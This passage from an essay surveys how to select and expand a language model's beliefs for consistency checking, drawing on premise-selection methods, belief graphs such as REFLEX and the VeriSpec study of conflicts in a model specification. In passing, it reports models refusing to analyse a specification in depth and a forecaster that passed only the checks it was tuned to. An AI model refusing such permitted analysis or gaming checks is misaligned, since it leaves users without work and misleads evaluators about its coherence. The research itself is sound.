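- Ticket times follow the clocks of the neighbouring zone, one hour behind.

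The checker selects the arrival-time belief at the first step because it shares the word "train", and the belief about the walk at the second because it shares "arrives". It then reports a false contradiction because it never selects the time-zone belief, which shares no word with the others. If the list had also included the obvious fact "The traveller has a ticket for the 14:00 train", the checker would have selected that fact at the first step and the time-zone belief at the second, and would not have reported a contradiction.

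### Choosing premises for a proof

A theorem prover searches for a proof of a conjecture from a list of axioms, and it does badly if the list is too long. *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (Hoder and Voronkov, 2011) uses some problems from CYC, a database of common-sense knowledge. Some of these problems came with over 3 million axioms, but all of those had proofs that used fewer than 20. Selecting every axiom connected to the conjecture by a chain of shared terms usually returned all or nearly all of the axioms, because terms such as "subclass" occur almost everywhere.

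Their method, SInE, lets a term bring in an axiom only if it is the rarest term in that axiom. The idea is that people tend to define rare terms by means of common ones, so the rare term shows what the axiom is about. This keeps "subclass" from bringing in the whole database, but it can also lose a proof. In one of their examples, the axioms state that:

- petrol is a liquid and stone is not;
- beverages are liquids;
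- beer is a beverage;
- Guinness and pilsner are beers.

Under a further axiom, a subclass of a subclass is a subclass. The conjecture is that beer is a liquid, and proving it requires the axiom "beer is a beverage". "Beer" occurs in three axioms and "beverage" in two, so "beer" is not the rarest term in that axiom and cannot trigger its selection. The program therefore finds no proof. If we delete the statement about pilsner, which the proof doesn't need, "beer" also occurs in only two axioms, the two terms tie, and the program can prove the conjecture.

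Hoder and Voronkov fix this with a tolerance setting. At a tolerance of 1.5, a term can bring in an axiom if it is at most 1.5 times as common as the rarest term in that axiom, which is enough for the beer example. The setting also makes the selection larger. For the CYC problems, the average selection grew from about 36,000 axioms to 1.3 million with no limit on the number of steps, and from 142 to 442 with a limit of two steps.

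SInE has been very useful despite these losses. The prover could solve 373 problems that each had at least 80,000 simple statements. It needed SInE for 187 of them, and only three could be solved without SInE but not with it.

MePo, a filter from the same period, calculates the share of an axiom's terms that already appear in the selection, giving less weight to common terms, and adds the axiom if that share is high enough. I expect it would leave out the belief about the time zone even if the ticket were on the list, because most of that belief's terms would not be in the selection yet.

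A proof needs all of its premises. *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection* makes this point against filters that score each axiom separately.

If a proof needs 20 axioms and a filter keeps each one with an independent probability of 95%, the filter keeps all 20 only 36% of the time. *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection* (2023) addresses this problem by selecting the axioms collectively, as a sequence.

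A missing belief is harder to notice in a consistency check than a missing premise is in theorem proving. When a prover fails on a conjecture that should be true, its user can widen the filter and try again. But if a checker drops a belief that belongs to a conflict, the result is "no conflict found", just as it would be for a sound answer.

Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, used SInE to look for conflicts directly. They picked a term, selected axioms around it with SInE, and ran a prover for a few seconds to look for a contradiction. They tested a version of the SUMO ontology with 55,588 formulae and found 653 contradictory selections. All the contradictions involved one faulty axiom, which defined the union of two sets with "instance" where it needed "member".

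The number of formulae selected greatly affected how many contradictions the prover found, an example of Cherniak's trade-off on file size. The prover found no contradictions when at most 100 formulae were added, 241 when the limit was 500, and 158 when it was 1,000. It also found none in four settings that typically selected more than 6,000 formulae, because it ran out of time.

They also damaged more than 6,000 statements in a library of formal mathematics by deliberately removing the condition "non-empty", then repaired whatever their search exposed. After seven rounds, the search found nothing more for a while, even though 3,590 of the 3,600 selections still contained a damaged statement.

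### Similarity of meaning

Filters based on shared words depend on how someone happened to phrase a belief. Huang and van Harmelen (2008), in *Using Semantic Distances for Reasoning with Inconsistent Ontologies*, therefore measured how often two terms appear on the same web pages. Let A be the number of pages that contain the more common term, B the number that contain the rarer one, C the number that contain both, and N the number of pages in the search engine's index. The distance is then

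(log A − log C) / (log N − log B).

Suppose A is a million, B is 100,000, C is 10,000 and N is 10 billion. With base-10 logarithms, the distance is (6 − 4) / (10 − 5) = 0.4. Terms that always appear together have a distance of 0.

This corrected the error about mad cows. "Mad cow" is closer to "sheep" (distance 0.61) than to "grass" (0.72), so the program followed the chain through sheep and concluded that mad cows are not vegetarians. The selection also grew by about one statement per step rather than many, but calculating all the distances took a lot of computation.

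Such comparisons take much less computation with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, and texts that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. A checker computes the embedding of each belief once and then retrieves the k beliefs whose embeddings are nearest to the answer's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. *Selection Strategies for Commonsense Knowledge* (Schon, 2022) uses one embedding in which "dog" has a similarity of 0.84 with "puppy" and 0.13 with "car".

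Schon represents an axiom by averaging the embeddings of its words, with more weight on rare ones. The average captures the axiom's topic but not what it states, so "it is an animal and fluffy" gets the same numbers as "it is an animal or fluffy". Current embedding models process whole sentences and can often distinguish such statements, but the nearest beliefs are still mostly on the same topic. In Schon's tests of theorem proving, the best method was a hybrid that works like SInE but also selects an axiom through words similar to its rarest term.

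In the train example, the beliefs nearest to "You can catch the 14:00 train" would probably be ones like "You can catch the 14:30 train" or "The 14:00 train leaves from platform 4". The beliefs about the arrival time and the walk have a fair chance of coming next, since both are about a station. The time-zone belief is about clocks and borders, so many of the model's beliefs about trains would rank above it. If the checker retrieves the top 20, it will probably find the beliefs that conflict but miss the one that resolves the conflict. Retrieving 200 might not help, because the time zone's relevance here has little to do with its topic.

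### Fixed relations

A checker can also construct the related statements instead of searching for them. Whatever an answer is about, it has a negation, and the two cannot both be true. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such relations to test models that forecast future events, where nobody can measure accuracy until the events have happened. Applied to the train, some of them look like this:

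| Relation | Questions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will I catch it? Will I miss it? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Will I catch it? Will I be on board when it leaves? | The probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | Will I catch it? Will I catch any train today? | The first is no higher than the second |
| Conditional | Will my incoming train be late? If so, will I catch the connection? Will both happen? | The first two multiplied give the third |

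Potash's comparison of direct and assembled answers uses another of the ten.

Models rarely satisfy these requirements exactly, so Paleka and colleagues measure how far off they are by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a statement with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If the model gives 60% to catching the train and 60% to missing it, V is about 0.04. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, and 0.01 is roughly the value for probabilities of 50% and 60%.

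"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" reports that, among the 2024 models tested, more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some relations, including ones on conditional probability, but was weak for others. The paper also describes a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they satisfy chosen relations. It became more consistent on those relations but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A model can therefore pass the checks it was adjusted to satisfy without being more coherent in general.

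Checking an answer against its negation or a paraphrase requires only the answer itself, but many other relations require a second question, and the checker has to decide which questions are relevant. Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant the questions in 2,000 combinations were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each relation. This avoided questions such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. But filtering this way also removes real connections that seem strange at first.

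Fixed relations are easy to check, and a failure is hard to dismiss because the requirement follows from logic or probability theory. But they miss conflicts that depend on particular facts. For example, a model that gives a 90% probability to catching the 14:00 and 10% to missing it passes the negation check, but the check wouldn't lead anyone to ask about the walk.

### Grouping by topic

A checker can also sort beliefs into files by subject, like those in Cherniak's account of memory. The most detailed example is VeriSpec. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) applied it to OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec contains rules rather than beliefs, but the problem of choosing what to compare is the same. Two rules conflict if both apply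 in some situation where no response can satisfy them both.

One reported conflict is between a rule that the model should change nothing in a text beyond what the user requested and a rule that code should normally run. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code back. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it leaves the error in.

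Xie and colleagues first replaced names such as OpenAI with invented ones, because models often refused to analyse the original text in depth. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. **Extract the rules.** The document already had 279 labels marking its principles, and an AI coding agent added 126, which gave 405 rules. Each rule records when it applies, what it requires and its level of authority. Xie and colleagues also attached the examples and exceptions needed to interpret it.
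2. **Assign topics.** AI agents proposed topics and wrote a yes-or-no test for membership in each. The final list had 45 topics, and 162 rules belonged to more than one.
3. **Form groups.** Sorting by topic and authority level produced 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. Merging small groups with related ones left 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
4. **Look for conflicts.** Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and show that the context did not resolve the matter.

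This produced 13 candidate conflicts, and two reviewers validated five of them. The total cost was $55.62, or $11.12 per validated conflict. One of the five arises when a local law requires the model to omit something and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to tell the user. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

Grouping the rules saves work by reducing the number of pairs to compare. The 405 rules form 405 × 404 / 2 = 81,810 pairs. The five levels of authority have 190, 15, 5, 87 and 108 rules, so 27,589 of those pairs are between rules at the same level. Comparing rules only within the 32 groups, which have at most 26 rules each, leaves no more than 32 × 325 = 10,400 pairs. The median group has 16 rules, or 120 pairs, so at least half of the groups have no more than 120 pairs each, which lowers the maximum to 16 × 120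 + 16 × 325 = 7,120.

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods, all using the same model and five attempts:

| Method | Reported | Validated | Cost per validated conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, coding agent | 9 | 0 | – |
| Whole document, single prompt | 16 | 0 | – |
| Text of each section | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by section | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
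| VeriSpec's groups, no evidence required | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

The clearest evidence for grouping rules by topic is the comparison with grouping them by section. Both methods used extracted rules and required the same evidence, but grouping by section found only the conflict about legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. It missed conflicts between sections, such as the one about code.

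The failure of the whole-document methods is harder to interpret. They often reported a tension between two passages and overlooked a nearby exception that resolved it. But they also did not have to supply the evidence that VeriSpec required. That requirement alone makes a large difference, since without it VeriSpec's own groups produced 221 reports, nearly all of them wrong. Nobody tested the whole document with the evidence requirement. There were also only five validated conflicts, so the differences between methods rest on a few cases.

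VeriSpec excludes some conflicts by design. It does not compare rules at different levels of authority, because under the Model Spec the higher-level rule wins. This removes 54,221 pairs. It also defines a conflict as between two rules, so it does not look for conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined.

The method can also miss other conflicts by accident. At least 20,469 of the same-level pairs, about three in four, never appeared in a group together. Most of these pairs are surely unrelated, but no one checked. The conflict about code was nearly missed. Xie and colleagues list one of its rules under "transformation fidelity" and the other under "output format adherence", so sorting by topic alone would have separated them. They ended up in the same group because the merging step joins small groups. Two rules from different large topics may never be grouped together. The method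 can also lose a conflict earlier, if the extraction overlooks a rule or separates it from the exception that matters.

### Can models map the connections themselves?

A language model might filter beliefs better than any of these rules if it could tell which beliefs in a list are relevant to each other. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested this ability in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, using artificial statements such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". They generated the statements from a graph that specified which pairs should be consistent, inconsistent or independent, then had models reconstruct the graph from the statements.

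The test used 76 graphs with 5 to 23 statements each. About 20% of the pairs of statements were connected in the sparse graphs, and about 73% in the dense ones. The score, called micro F1, runs from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 0.90 on sparse graphs and 0.69 on dense ones, and the open model QwQ-32B scored 0.92 and 0.62. GPT-4o scored under 0.8 on sparse graphs and around 0.5 on dense ones.

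The sparse scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that labeled every pair independent would already get about 0.8 if the score counts all three labels equally. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would very likely do better.

Real beliefs are harder than the artificial statements for two reasons that stronger models do not remove. First, two artificial statements about the living room's temperature are obviously related, whereas the time zone is relevant to the train only through an unstated assumption. Second, even a perfect graph of pairs would show no conflict in the train example, because any two of the three statements are compatible.

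### Comparing the filters

The costs below are for a long list of beliefs, and the misses are the ones each filter is most prone to.

| Filter | Cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language splitting | High: needs all beliefs in logical form | None in principle, but it rarely narrows the list |
| Step-by-step widening by shared names | Low per step, but the selection grows fast | A belief in different words, or at the end of a long chain |
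| SInE and MePo | Very low once the terms are counted | A needed premise whose link runs through a common term (SInE), or one that mentions mostly new things (MePo) |
| Embedding similarity | Low: one embedding per belief, then a search | A belief on another topic, such as the time zone |
| Fixed relations | Low: a few extra questions per answer | Any conflict that depends on particular facts |
| Grouping by topic | Moderate: $55.62 for 405 rules | A conflict between rules in different groups |
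| A model mapping all pairs | High: the number of pairs grows with the square of the list | Links through unstated assumptions, and conflicts among three or more beliefs |

The filters miss different things, so adding a second kind of filter will often help more than widening the first. In the train example, a checker could use fixed relations to test the answer itself, embeddings to find the arrival time and the walk, and shared words to get from the ticket to the time zone. These filters can find the time-zone belief only if it is already on the list. A checker who has never thought of time zones would first have to get the model to state that belief, for example by asking for the reasons behind the 14:00.

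## Deciding how far to expand a justification

Asking for the reasons behind an answer can add new beliefs to the checker's list, but each reply contains more statements to ask about, so the checker has to decide when to stop.

### How REFLEX expands an answer

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, turned this kind of questioning into an algorithm. Their system, REFLEX, handles a multiple-choice question in six steps:

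1. Turn each possible answer into a statement.
2. Prompt the model for premises that together would imply the statement.
3. Ask the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises really imply the statement, and record its confidence in each reply.
4. Add the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true, and expand the negation as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new statement, down to a fixed maximum depth. Kassner and colleagues set it at five.
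6. Pass the whole belief graph to a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the cheapest way to make the labels "true" and "false" fit the rules.

The penalty for changing a belief or breaking a rule increases with the model's confidence in that belief or rule. At least one answer must be accepted as true, and accepting more than one adds a penalty.

Step 3 matters because a model may give a reason and then deny it when asked. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) inspected 100 answers from GPT-3 and found this fault, among others.

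Kassner and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. The model affirmed both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth", and was more confident about the second. Its justification for the first was that mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal, and for the second that rodents give live birth and a spider is a rodent. It also affirmed that spiders do not give live birth. The solver changed "spiders give live birth" to false, which left the giraffe as the answer.

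Some invented numbers show how the solver can overrule the more confident belief. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 for "giraffes give live birth", 0.9 for "spiders give live birth", 0.7 for "spiders do not give live birth" and 0.9 for the rule that leads from mammals to giraffes. Accepting two answers costs 1, and so does affirming both a statement and its negation. Suppose also that the model, when asked, denies that a spider is a rodent, so that the second set of reasons supports nothing. Leaving out the other negations, the main options are:

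| Beliefs given up | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| "Spiders do not give live birth" | 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 |
| "Giraffes give live birth" and "Spiders do not give live birth" | 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 for the broken rule = 2.4 |
| "Spiders give live birth" | 0.9 |

Without the expansion, the solver would have only the two answers and the penalty for accepting both. Rejecting "giraffe" would add a penalty of 0.8 and rejecting "spider" would add 0.9, so the solver would keep "spider" as the answer.

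### What REFLEX fixed and what it missed

To measure inconsistency, Kassner and colleagues take all the rules whose premises the model affirms and calculate the share whose conclusion it does not affirm:

τ = (rules with true premises and a false conclusion) / (rules with true premises).

Consistency is 1 − τ, where τ is the fraction of rules the model violates. In one violation, the model affirmed that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it denied that conclusion. If it violated 13 out of 100 such rules, τ would be 0.13 and consistency would be 87%.

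Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions with a model of 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards:

| Test set | Consistency, model alone | With REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | With REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Some gain in consistency was expected because the solver is designed to remove the violations that τ counts. This measure also excludes conflicts outside the graph, a problem discussed in a later section. Accuracy hardly changed, so the solver must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

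Kassner and colleagues then examined 50 random EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX had answered incorrectly. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. One question was which organ a person cannot survive losing, with the liver, a lung and a kidney as the options. REFLEX chose the lung, because the graph did not include the fact that a person can live with only one lung.

In about another 30% of cases, the solver failed to correct a false belief, either because the model's confidence in it was too high or because the graph contained too little evidence against it. Bad rules accounted for about 10%. One such rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. The other causes were ambiguous statements and questions with several valid answers, at about 10% each.

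Expanding the justification further would probably not have helped in the lung example. The missing fact bears directly on the answer, so it belongs in the first round, where the model happened to give other reasons. The same effort would have been better used to ask for more reasons in that round, or to ask why someone might survive losing a lung.

### Belief graphs with newer models

Current models are much better at noticing contradictions between statements once they have the statements side by side. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test with 380 contradictory sets of directions between places on an imaginary map. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of them, and the reasoning model o4-mini noticed it in 99%.

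They also weigh evidence on both sides more consistently. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models saw a supporting finding and a matching refuting one, first separately and then together. The two separate changes in a model's belief should add up to the joint change. The discrepancy in the odds was about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 14% for Claude Opus 5, and a factor of nearly six for the open model Qwen3 before further training.

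If models can judge the statements in front of them this well, a check is more likely to fail because nobody asked for the right statement than because a model misjudged one. Newer belief graphs address this. In *MArgE* (2025), several models each build a tree of arguments for and against a claim, and the system merges similar arguments. *ART* (2026) uses a single model both to support and to attack each statement. The graph in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has separate places for opposing positions and for uncertainties, and changing a basic assumption automatically changes the strength of the main claim.

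Kassner and colleagues suggested keeping one belief graph across many questions. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly proposes keeping a running record of what the model's answers commit it to and having a solver check that record after each new answer.

The newer graphs are not deeper, however. *ART* stops at depth two to save computation, and *MArgE* stops at whatever layer the user sets.

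### What another level costs

Suppose each statement leads to three new ones. The answer has three reasons, those have nine, and so on. The total down to depth d is

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^d = (3^(d+1) − 1) / 2.

| Depth | New statements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 |
| 4 | 81 | 121 |
| 5 | 243 | 364 |
| 6 | 729 | 1,093 |

If each statement has three reasons, the last level contains about two thirds of the statements, and going one level deeper roughly triples the work. The number of reasons per statement matters as much as the depth. At depth 5, two reasons per statement produce 63 statements, while five produce 3,906.

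The work of testing the statements together grows even faster, because the number of sets of three rises from about 8 million at depth 5 to about 217 million at depth 6.

REFLEX's graphs typically had about 600 statements, including negations. Kassner and colleagues report that the solver took less than a millisecond per question, while each call to the model took about two seconds. Running all the calls for one level in parallel would cut the total time to about ten seconds but would not reduce the number of calls.

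Deeper statements are also less likely to matter. If each reason has an 80% chance of being relevant to the statement above it, a chain of five reasons stays relevant only about a third of the time.

If the replies eventually start repeating, the checker could continue until nothing new appears. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tried this with facts instead of reasons. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for facts about Hammurabi, then about every person, place or thing those facts mentioned, and so on, staying within the topic of ancient Babylon. All ten runs ended by themselves, after about three hours, 20 levels and 11,700 facts. A narrower topic, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, took 11 levels.

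With prompts in Italian, German or French, the process was still running after 96 hours, mainly because the model kept generating slightly different names for the same things. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million facts by then, most of them hallucinated.

A run that ends has still not found everything the model would affirm. In repeated runs on Babylon with identical settings, only about a third of the items matched exactly, although more than half had a close equivalent. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a public tool for such extractions, describes the result as a lower bound on what a model holds. When a run stops producing new items, it has therefore exhausted only that line of questioning.

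### Fixed depth and fixed budget

A fixed depth is the simplest stopping rule, and using the same depth for every answer makes results easy to compare. But it ignores where inconsistencies are likely to be. In the train example, a limit of one would leave out the timetable that the arrival time is based on, while a limit of five would lead to hundreds of questions about matters such as why railways publish timetables.

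With a fixed budget, the checker decides how many statements to collect and can spread them unevenly. At three statements per request, a budget of 100 new statements covers the first three levels completely (39 statements) and three quarters of the fourth, or it can follow a single line of reasons down for 33 levels. Covering whole levels suits a checker who has no idea where a conflict might be, while following one line suits a checker who already distrusts a particular premise. A budget keeps the check to a manageable size, but the checker still needs some way to choose between such plans.

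### Stopping where the model is confident

Maieutic prompting saves effort by ending a branch of explanations when the model seems sure. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete both "True, because" and "False, because" for a statement, then did the same for each explanation. They stopped at any explanation that was "logically integral", meaning that the model affirms it and denies its negation, or the reverse. "One is a number that comes before zero" was not logically integral, because GPT-3 also affirmed that one comes after zero. They set a maximum depth of two and discarded branches that had not reached a logically integral statement by then.

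On a set of common-sense statements, accuracy was 61.3% with a maximum tree depth of one, 72.5% with two and 72.4% with three. Jung and colleagues suggest that explanations drift off topic as the tree gets deeper.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023) apply a similar principle in *The Art of Socratic Questioning*. ChatGPT answered a question and rated its confidence as high, medium or low, stopping if the rating was high. Otherwise it generated simpler sub-questions, answered them in the same way, and used the answers as hints for another attempt. Limits on depth and on the number of attempts at each question kept the process from running forever. On mathematics problems, raising the limit on attempts improved accuracy, while raising the limit on depth reduced it.

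| System | Ends a branch when | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| REFLEX | It reaches the maximum depth | 5 |
| Maieutic prompting | The model affirms a statement and denies its negation, or the reverse | 2 |
| Socratic questioning | The model rates its confidence as high | Varied between tests |

Both confidence rules were designed to improve answers, and focusing on what the model is unsure about makes sense for that purpose. They are much less suitable for finding errors, because a model with a firm false belief will affirm the statement and deny its negation with high confidence, and the checker will never prompt it for reasons.

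Suppose a graph has 100 statements. The model assigns high confidence to 80 of them, 4 of which are false, and low confidence to the other 20, 6 of which are false. Its confidence is informative, since 95% of the high-confidence statements are true, compared with 70% of the rest. But a checker that expands only the low-confidence statements will never expand four of the ten false ones, however large its budget.

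Xu, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's overconfidence led it to generate few sub-questions. It used an average of 3.68 hints on questions it got wrong and 3.28 on those it got right, so relying on its confidence did little to focus effort on the questions it got wrong.

In REFLEX, high confidence protects an error in another way, because changing a confident belief carries a larger penalty. The model strongly believed that a river delta is a water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water, but it also correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water. Changing the correct belief resolved the contradiction with the smallest penalty.

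Xu and colleagues found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that a model may answer a factual question the same way every time and still change its answer after mild interference from the context, so high confidence does not show that a true belief is secure.

Related problems arise with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers want to stop this working once it has served its purpose. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for doing so on five models and eight sets of tasks. The methods rely on signals such as confidence or a provisional answer that has stopped changing, and none was consistently best. Stopping early sometimes left a correct answer with a weaker justification, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to check the reasons. But longer reasoning sometimes turned a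 correct answer into a wrong one, so stopping later is not always safer.

A checker can at least set the confidence threshold more carefully. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user choose an acceptable level of risk and sets the thresholds to match. One threshold stops the reasoning when the model is confident, and another stops it when the problem looks unsolvable. This can keep the overall error rate within the target, but the model may still be confident in the errors that remain.

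### Stopping at common ground

People who ask each other for reasons usually stop when they reach something they both accept. A checker can likewise stop expanding a justification at statements that need no further support, such as "13:50 plus 15 minutes is 14:05" or the arrival time on the station's display. The decision to stop then depends on what other people accept or can look up rather than on the model's confidence.

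Common ground depends on who is asking. A traveller may accept the printed timetable, while a station manager who knows about engineering works would ask whether it applies today. The justification may therefore need to go deeper for the manager.

A checker that stops at any statement almost anyone would accept can miss a shared assumption that nobody has checked. For example, almost anyone would accept that a 14:00 train leaves when the station clock shows 14:00, so the checker would stop there without examining the assumption about the time zone. Stopping when several models agree has the same weakness, since they may have learned the same mistake. It is safer to stop only at statements that someone has checked against an outside source, although for many questions that will leave some branches with no place to stop.

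### Stopping when another level no longer pays

None of these rules depends on how much a mistake would matter. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed treating each step of a search as a decision, taken only if its expected benefit outweighs the computing time it takes. Their program for the board game Othello chose which positions to examine in this way. It soundly beat a standard search program that used the same method to evaluate positions, while examining far fewer of them.

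For a consistency check, the benefit of another level is the chance that it reveals a conflict, multiplied by the loss from missing that conflict. Suppose a missed conflict costs 500, and finding it avoids the whole loss. The checker estimates the following for the next three levels:

| Next level | Chance of revealing a conflict | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 40 | 3 | 37 |
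| Second | 0.03 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Third | 0.01 | 5 | 27 | −22 |

The checker should stop after the second level. The third would be worth checking only if the chance of finding a conflict there were above 27/500, or 5.4%, or if a missed conflict cost more than 2,700. A traveller who would only have to wait for the next train can therefore stop checking earlier than one who would miss a flight.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that, under the best possible strategy, the expected cost of computation never exceeds the value of perfect information. If the three levels contain all the conflicts, knowing about them for certain would be worth about 0.12 × 500 = 60, so no sensible plan for this answer has an expected cost above 60.

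The weak point of the calculation is its column of chances, which are guesses. The third level would be worth expanding if it had a 6% chance of revealing a conflict, and a checker has no obvious way to tell 6% from 1% for a single answer. A checker could improve these estimates by expanding a random sample of answers to different depths and counting the conflicts that appear at each level. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes a similar experiment, which gives models reasoning budgets at random to measure what further computation achieves. The counts would still leave out any conflicts that expansion cannot find.

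The rule can also fail even when the chances are right, because it considers only one step at a time. Suppose the traveller can reach the station only on the incoming train, and the checker asks which train that is. The model's answer, the 12:20 from the harbour, conflicts with nothing. The checker then asks about the 12:20 and learns that it runs along the coast. This gives the checker its first reason to ask about the coastal line, which is closed today according to the model.

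Suppose each of these two requests subtracts 3 from the net benefit of checking. The first cannot reveal a conflict by itself, so its net benefit looks like −3 and the checker stops. But if the two requests together have a 4% chance of revealing a conflict worth 500, their expected benefit is 20, which leaves a net benefit of 14 after subtracting 3 for each request.

Russell and Wefald recognised that treating each step as if it were the last is "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this one-step rule continues, the best strategy does too, so the rule's only mistake is to stop too early. They explain that changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that the estimated value of a single step is often zero.

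The full definition avoids this mistake. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation should include the improvement from continuing in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for all the steps. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable, though some reasoning about what to compute can still be better than none.

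A practical compromise is to evaluate two levels at a time. This would have caught the closed line, but it would not change the decision in the table, where the second and third levels together cost 36 and have an expected benefit of 20.

The checker should make this calculation instead of letting the model decide when to stop. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared budget among problems, they respond only weakly to how many points each one is worth. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* points out that training may favour long responses whether or not they are more accurate, in which case a model could continue long after doing so stops helping.

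### Asking for reasons against the answer

These rules all determine how long to continue, but the kind of question the checker asks matters at least as much. If it asks for supporting reasons, it gets statements that make the answer more likely, and if it asks for the reasons behind those, it gets more of the same. It could therefore expand the justification for the 14:00 forever without reaching the 15-minute walk.

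If the checker instead asks why the traveller might miss the train, the walk is likely to come up in the first round. REFLEX does something similar by expanding the negation of every statement. On development questions from EntailmentBank, Kassner and colleagues left out one type of rule at a time. Removing the rules that connect statements to their negations lowered consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other types caused. When Jung and colleagues tested their method without asking for explanations of both "true" and "false", accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.4%.

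Careful wording of the request can make the reply more useful. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to identify what would have to be true for the answer to be false, and to build a positive case against the answer instead of just noting a lack of evidence. In the train example, the reply might mention a late arrival, a long walk or a closed platform. The checker can then ask about each one separately.

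Models can be good at arguing from a belief to a contradiction when the belief is known to be mistaken. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025), models had to reason from a programming student's misconception to a contradiction. GPT-5 with medium effort produced a valid line of reasoning in 91% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning did so in 63%. But a model that has to argue against a correct answer may produce false objections, so the checker should count an objection only if the model also affirms it in reply to a neutral question.

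That question belongs in a new conversation. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), models tested on classifying logical fallacies step by step rarely corrected an early mistake and instead kept their later choices consistent with it.

The objections need expanding too. Someone might object that the walk gets you to the platform at 14:05, which is too late, but the 14:00 on the ticket could be in another zone's time. Debate relies on a motivated opponent to look for such replies without being told to. A single checker can get part of the benefit by asking for three reasons for and three against every statement. Two rounds of this produce 43 statements, including the answer, compared with 364 for five rounds of supporting reasons alone. The 43 could include both the walk and the time zone.

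## Testing the chosen beliefs together

A checker can list every relevant belief and still miss a conflict, because a consistency judge can assess only the statements it receives together. If no test includes all the conflicting statements, every test will find no conflict. The checker therefore has to decide how to group the statements, from one at a time to all at once.

### One claim at a time

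Much automatic fact-checking tests claims one at a time. A program splits an answer into short claims, looks up evidence for each one and labels the claim as supported or not. This requires one simple test per claim.

Consistency checks are needed because the labels on individual claims can be wrong. If every label were right, the claims labeled true could not conflict. A program that labels 97% of claims correctly will get all of 30 claims right only about 40% of the time. A claim can also have a source and still be false. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the example of an incident report built from dozens of passages. Each statement in the report has support somewhere, so checking them one by one would pass them all, even though the passages disagree about dates and causes.

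### Two at a time

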